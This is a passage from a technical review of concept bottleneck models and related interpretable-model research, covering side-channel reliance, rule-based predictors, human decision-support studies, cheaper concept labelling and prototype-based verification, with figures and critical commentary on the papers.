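People can also change the rules in a fixed rulebook. Debot and colleagues gave CMR too few rules to cover every way of making each sum, and it learned vague rules that covered several cases. They then added most of the missing rules by hand and continued training. In every run, CMR learned to use the new rules and corrected its own.

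Users could also prove properties of a model before using it. In a CelebA rulebook with 12 concepts, every rule for "wavy hair" either requires "not bald" or can never be true. Whichever rule the selector picks, the model can't predict wavy hair for someone it has classified as bald. The proof doesn't cover the concept encoder, which may misclassify a bald person as not bald.

Such guarantees are only as strong as the rulebook. Debot and colleagues prove that, with just three rules, the selector can produce any answer it likes:

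- The first rule ignores all concepts and is always true.
- The second requires every concept to be present.
- The third requires every concept to be absent.

The selector can answer "yes" by picking the first rule. It can answer "no" by picking the second rule if any concept is absent and the third if all are present. All three rules are readable, but the decision depends entirely on the selector. Debot and colleagues present this as a strength because it lets CMR match any neural network's accuracy in principle. They also recognise the danger and add a training term that favours rules resembling the concepts of the positive examples they apply to. The term discourages empty rules but doesn't forbid them. When the digit concepts were incomplete, no model limited to the concepts exceeded 78% accuracy, so much of CMR's 94.7% must have come through the selector.

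### Measuring how much a model relies on its side channel

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. A model has *functional interpretability* if people can follow how it calculates the label, for example with a logic rule or a weighted sum. It has *representation interpretability* if every input to that calculation is readable. A weighted sum that puts all its weight on one unlabelled neuron has only functional interpretability, while a large neural network that uses only clean concept values has only representation interpretability.

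DCR and CMR have functional interpretability. To test for the other property, Debot and Marra run each model twice, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by something that doesn't depend on the input, such as its average value over the training data. The *Sidechannel Independence Score* (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both runs give the same answer.

They illustrate the score's precision with a model that scores 60% on 1,000 test cases, and give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%. This interval is too narrow. The inequality they use bounds the chance of an error of at least ε by 2·exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of cases. Setting this bound to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε ≈ 0.043, so the interval should be about 55.7% to 64.3%.

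CEM, DCR and CMR all had low scores when trained only for accuracy. CEM relied on its side channel even for adding digits, where the concepts contain all the information needed for the task. Debot and Marra then added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the two runs. The penalty raised the scores, and developers can adjust its weight to choose how much accuracy to give up. On CelebA, it lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% for a model that predicts labels with a weighted sum of concepts and side-channel neurons. It also shifted many of the model's heaviest weights for "young" from unlabelled neurons to concepts such as "gray hair".

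On digit sums, DCR could be accurate or independent of its side channel, but not both. Without the side channel, it has to use one fixed rule for each sum, but a sum of 17 needs two (9 and 8, or 8 and 9). A low score can therefore mean that a model switches between correct rules, as DCR did in its original digit experiment. Debot and Marra still count this switching against a model, because the user can't see why a network picked one rule over another.

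CMR should have avoided this problem, since without its selector it can apply all its rules at once and predict "yes" if any is true. It still did poorly, but Debot and Marra had switched off the training term that favours meaningful rules, so the test may understate what the original CMR can do. When they supplied rules from a decision tree, CMR had near-perfect accuracy and SIS. The rulebook design can therefore work without a side channel when the concepts are complete and the rules are good.

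### Barbiero's definition of interpretability

DCR and CMR follow a general design principle that *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) calls "neural generation, interpretable execution". A neural network produces the concepts and the parameters of a simple model, and the simple model produces the answer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car approaches an intersection. A network estimates whether there is an ambulance or a green light and gives each a weight, such as 2 for the ambulance. A weighted sum determines whether the car brakes. Anyone can check the sum, but the network may produce different weights at the next intersection.

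The same paper proposes calling a system interpretable to a user if that user can interact with it and accurately forecast its outputs. In its example, Donald Duck has lost the manual for his thermostat. He learns that setting 6 makes the room too hot and setting 4 makes it comfortable. He can then predict a setting's effect by translating it into "high heat" or "medium heat" and reasoning from there, without knowing how the thermostat works.

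Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a formal definition. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's terms into the user's. The model is interpretable to that user if

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

for every input x. Running the model and translating its answer must give the same result as translating the input and reasoning about it oneself. If this holds for only some inputs, the model is partly interpretable.

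Checking every input is usually impossible, since even 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰ different images. Ten yes-or-no concepts have only 1,024 combinations, which is the formal argument for using concepts. This argument holds only if the label depends solely on the concepts and the parameters of the final calculation.

DCR does badly by this definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* acknowledges that a model's behaviour on new data is unpredictable when its parameters depend on the input, and it recommends a fixed memory like CMR's. With CMR, a user can work out each rule's output in advance. But if those outputs differ, the user also has to predict which rule the selector will choose, and the selector is an ordinary neural network.

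### Do concepts help people decide?

The definition depends on the user, so experiments with people are a natural way to test whether readable concepts are useful. For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiments so far, two studies with 705 participants in total. They used an ordinary CBM with six concepts and a weighted sum as its label predictor, so the results don't show whether DCR's or CMR's rules would help.

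In the first study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the second, 342 people told apart two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items and received no feedback. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. They assigned participants to one of four kinds of support:

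| Support | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

For emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. For sparrows, only the two kinds that included concepts were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the label alone. Seeing concepts helped most clearly on emails that the model had misclassified, where people who saw concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

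The sparrow results need some caution because Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks. The group without support lost far more people than the others, so the remaining groups may differ in more than the support they received. The researchers also picked photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoids the problem with CUB's voted labels.

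People generally used corrections as intended. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. Their accuracy was 88% on the items where they changed a concept and 79% on the rest. With emails, where it is less clear whether a concept applies, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and they were no more accurate on the emails where they made changes.

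About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow results, accuracy among the rest of the group was 86%, just significantly better than with the label alone (p = 0.049). But the people who chose to make changes may have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, but attentiveness may matter more when the task is unfamiliar.

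## Cheaper concept labels, and checking what the learned concepts refer to

Building a CBM requires training the network, labelling the concepts, and checking that both the labels and the learned concepts mean what their names suggest. Barbiero and his co-authors have worked on all three tasks, but a method that makes one easier often leaves the others just as hard or makes them harder.

### Adding concepts to a trained network

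Many organisations already have a network that does the task well and don't want to train another. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *AnyCBMs*, convert such a network by adding two small networks to it. The first takes the list of numbers at one of the original network's layers and predicts concepts from it. The second turns those concepts back into the list that a later layer would have produced, and the rest of the original network continues from there. Only the two additions need training, and the original weights stay fixed. If h is the list at the earlier layer, φ(h) is what the original network would make of it, and e and d are the two additions, the aim is

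d(e(h)) = φ(h).

This can hold exactly only if the concepts keep everything that φ(h) depends on. Two images with the same concepts must get the same output, so d cannot restore information that e has discarded, although Dominici and colleagues suggest that it could.

In practice, an approximate match was enough. On CUB, the converted network had an AUC of 90.3% for species, compared with 90.5% for the original and 90.0% for an ordinary CBM. It predicted concepts slightly better than the CBM (84.8% against 83.0%), and correcting its concepts worked about as well as correcting the CBM's.

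The additions still need concept labels, but these can come from a different dataset, which doesn't need task labels. To test this, Dominici and colleagues trained a network to tell odd from even digits in colour images, then trained the additions on grey images with concept labels. On colour images, the converted network was 98.6% accurate, the same as the original, while a CBM trained on the grey images reached only 74.4%. On grey images, the CBM was 99.3% accurate and the converted network 89.8%. The converted network keeps the original's weaknesses as well as its strengths. It also got only 90.9% of the concepts right on colour images. Either most of those mistakes didn't matter for telling odd from even, or the concept scores leaked, which Dominici and colleagues didn't measure.

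*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* presents a method that makes a trained network respond to corrections, using only a small validation set with concept labels. Post-hoc CBMs, which Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou had introduced earlier in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead put a new label predictor on top of the concepts.

### Learning concepts without labels

The simplest way to reduce the number of labels needed is to use fewer concepts, and CEM made doing so less damaging. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025), a paper Barbiero co-authored, introduces the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), which needs no concept labels. LCBM starts with a fixed number of unnamed concepts. For each one, it computes an embedding from the image and compares that embedding with a learned reference vector. The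 closer the match, the more likely the model is to count the concept as present.

Training favours concepts that predict the label and contain enough information to reconstruct the image. It also pushes each concept's average probability over a batch of images towards a rate the developers choose, such as 20%. The developers want the model to mark each concept as clearly present in a fifth of the images and clearly absent from the rest. If the rate applied to every image separately, the model would instead learn to give every concept a 20% probability in every image.

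On seven image datasets, LCBM came within 1 to 2 points of an ordinary network. To test whether its concepts resembled human ones, the researchers matched them with human-labelled concepts and computed an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match. LCBM scored 0.81 on adding digits but only 0.55 on CUB. The researchers also asked 72 people to spot the odd image out in a group that otherwise illustrated one concept. People were up to 25 points more accurate with LCBM's concepts than with those of BotCL, an earlier model that learns without labels.

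Somebody still has to look at the images and decide what each LCBM concept represents. One concept seems to stand for long, slender objects, which is recognisable but not obviously useful for checking a prediction. Researchers had a similar job when DCR learned digits without labels. LCBM also has the same side channel as DCR, because its prediction is a weighted sum of yes-or-no concepts whose weights come from the embeddings and change from image to image.

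### Sharing the labels

Several hospitals that have each labelled a few findings in their own X-rays could train one model together, but privacy rules may forbid them to pool the images. Federated learning trains a shared model by exchanging weights instead of data. It normally assumes that everyone trains the same fixed network, which doesn't suit hospitals with different concept lists.

*Federated Concept-Based Models* (Fenoglio, Casanova et al., 2026), which Barbiero also co-authored, therefore gives each concept its own module. A hospital trains only the modules for concepts it has labelled, and a central server averages the updates for each module. When a new hospital brings a new concept, the server adds a module and adjusts the parts that use it, without retraining the whole model. In the models that let concepts depend on each other, each hospital also reports how confident it is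 in every dependency, and the server keeps the ones with the most support.

In tests on synthetic data and two sets of medical images, accuracy and the effect of corrections were comparable to those of models trained with all the labels in one place. A hospital could also get predictions for concepts it had never labelled. Hospitals still have to label concepts, but they share the work. The method presumably works best when they agree on what each concept means. If two hospitals use different thresholds for "enlarged heart", the server averages their differences into one module.

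### Labels from vision-language models

Another option is to label the concepts with a vision-language model, which learns from images paired with text and so can judge whether a description fits a picture. CLIP, one of the best known, turns an image and a phrase such as "black wings" into two vectors, and their similarity serves as a graded label. Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever matches the phrase, and LLaVA answers questions about the image. Developers then train a CBM on these labels as if people had supplied them.

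*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), which Barbiero co-authored, tested how good such labels are. It used CUB, CelebA with 39 attributes as concepts and gender as the label, and Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes where the task is to detect a red pill shape. All the models had to use the same concepts that people had labelled. The table compares the machine labels with the human ones. Precision falls when the machine marks absent concepts as present, and recall falls when it misses concepts that are present.

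| Labelling model | Shapes3D: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The results are worst on Shapes3D, even though its concepts are plain colours and shapes that any of these models should recognise. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too different from the photographs the models were trained on.

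Poor labels often did little harm to task accuracy, though on Shapes3D the CBMs trained on labels from Grounding DINO and LLaVA predicted the task almost at random. The next table gives the F1 score for the task and a score for how well each CBM predicts the human concept labels:

| Source of labels | Shapes3D: task / concepts | CelebA: task / concepts | CUB: task / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
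| CLIP (Label-Free CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

Debole and colleagues call the concept score an AUC, but an AUC of 0.25 would mean that a model usually ranks images without a concept above images with it, which is hard to believe for so many concepts. It is safer to use the scores to rank the models than to treat them as absolute values. On CUB, the CBM trained on CLIP's labels names species almost as well as the one trained on human labels, but it is far worse at predicting the concepts that are supposed to explain its answers. It probably names species well because its image network had already been trained on CUB. Another CLIP-based model without that training scored only 0.27 at naming species.

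They also measured leakage by checking whether the predicted concepts least related to the label still predict it better than the true ones do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the CelebA model trained on human labels scored 0.41, and those trained on labels from Grounding DINO and LLaVA scored 0.92 and 0.99. On CUB, all the models trained on machine labels scored 0.02 or less. These low scores are weak evidence that little leaks if the human labels are the usual voted ones, because those already identify the species and predicted concepts can add little information about it.

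These labelling models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and better ones should make fewer mistakes. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, had GPT-4.1 label CUB's attributes using example pictures of each one. It agreed with the human labels 69.5% of the time when it saw 25 photographs at once and 74.0% when it saw one at a time. Both figures are well below Grounding DINO's above, but the comparison is probably unfair, because GPT-4.1 was scored against the crowdworkers' original labels, and some of the disagreements must be human errors.

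Machine labels are cheap. With GPT-4.1, labelling up to 1,000 images for one concept cost about $0.14, or roughly $39 for the 278 concepts these researchers used on CUB. Labelling the 2,648 concepts they used on ImageNet, a much larger set of everyday photographs, cost about $370. Showing the model those images one at a time would have cost $9,250.

### High accuracy with meaningless concepts

De Santis, Tong and colleagues also replaced every concept name for CUB with a random word, producing concepts such as "bird pizza". They had the labelling models look for these concepts in the photographs and trained CBMs on the resulting labels. The CBMs still classified the birds much more accurately than chance (0.5% for 200 species).

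VLG-CBM, the design that uses Grounding DINO, was the most extreme case. With random words, it came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. VLG-CBM normally assigns each concept to certain species in advance and looks for it only in photographs of those species, so "bird pizza" becomes little more than another name for a species. When the researchers looked for every concept in every photograph, accuracy fell sharply and real concepts did slightly better than random ones, at least when each prediction relied on few concepts.

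Their own model takes its concepts from the patterns a trained network has learned, then uses GPT-4.1 to name and label them. Its real concepts clearly outperformed random words when about three to five concepts accounted for 95% of a prediction. When it took ten or more concepts to reach 95%, most of the advantage disappeared.

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law. They attribute this to the concept encoder and the label predictor both being linear. If z is the list of features from the image network, and A and B are the weights of the concept encoder and the label predictor, the prediction is B(Az), which equals (BA)z, so the two layers amount to one layer applied directly to the features. With enough concepts,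 the label predictor can undo whatever the concept encoder did. Their image network produces 2,048 features, and 2,500 random strings give 2,500 different weighted sums of them, which is usually enough to recover the original features.

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step in the concept encoder to block this shortcut. Irrelevant concepts then lower accuracy by about 25 points, so the choice of concepts at least makes a difference. But accuracy is still around 60%, whereas guessing would give 1%.

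High task accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a CBM's concepts mean anything. A more useful figure is how much accuracy drops when the same model uses random words as concepts, with the same number of concepts per prediction, but most CBM papers don't report it. The same caution applies to the results for AnyCBM and LCBM. For those models, the comparisons with human concept labels are more informative than how close their task accuracy is to an ordinary network's.

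### Checking concepts against pictures

Even a concept that agrees with human labels may depend on the wrong part of the image. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026), also co-authored by Barbiero, introduces the Prototype-Grounded Concept Model (PGCM) to make such errors visible. A PGCM predicts concepts by comparing parts of an image with stored example pictures, called prototypes.

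For a face, a separate network first extracts the skin, hair, lips and nose. PGCM compares each part with every prototype and gives each prototype a probability. Every prototype has concept scores, and the part's scores are the average of these, weighted by the probabilities. If a patch of hair matches one prototype with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3, and their scores for "brown hair" are 0.9 and 0.1, the patch scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The model rounds this to "yes" before predicting the label.

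All the prototypes and their concepts fit in one table, which a person can read before using the model. One row for CelebA shows a piece of blond hair next to "bangs, blond hair, wavy hair". If a row shows dark hair but lists "blond hair", the user can correct the entry or delete the row. Halfway through training, the model replaces each prototype with the most similar real image part from the training data, so people don't have to interpret blurry, made-up images. It also computes each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector contains nothing that isn't in the picture.

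PGCM was about as accurate as an ordinary CBM on CUB (63.4% against 63.6%) and on a task of adding coloured digits. On CelebA, its task accuracy was 1 point lower and its concept accuracy almost 3 points lower. To test the repairs, Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s in the training data. Some prototypes then showed one digit but were labelled as another. Deleting those prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary CBM has no table to repair, so its developers would have to find the bad labels and retrain it.

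Correcting a single image can also fix more concepts than in an ordinary CBM. If a user says that a bird's wings are white, PGCM can rule out every prototype without white wings, which may fix other concepts too. This helped a lot on CUB, where many concepts occur together. On CelebA, where concepts are less closely related, correcting them one by one worked better.

The table saves less work as it gets longer. PGCM used 30 prototypes for the digits, 120 for CelebA and 350 for CUB. With CUB's 112 concepts, 350 prototypes make 39,200 entries to check, which is a lot for one person but far fewer than the dataset's 1.3 million concept labels. Colamonaco and colleagues didn't test how well people find the mistakes. The table also can't show why the model treats two pictures as similar. A neural network computes the similarity, and it might match two patches of hair by their lighting when a person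 would assume it matched them by colour.

Margeloiu and colleagues had found that saliency maps for "leg color" missed the leg. PGCM could in principle rule this out, because when it cuts out a part, it blacks out the rest of the image, so a prediction made from the hair can't depend on the background. A version that cut out birds' legs could predict leg colour only from the cut-out, but Colamonaco and colleagues didn't build one. For CUB, they treated the whole photograph as a single part and used features from a network already trained to recognise the species and the concepts. A prototype is then an entire bird, and a user who sees "yellow legs" next to it can confirm that the legs are yellow, but not that the model used the legs to decide.
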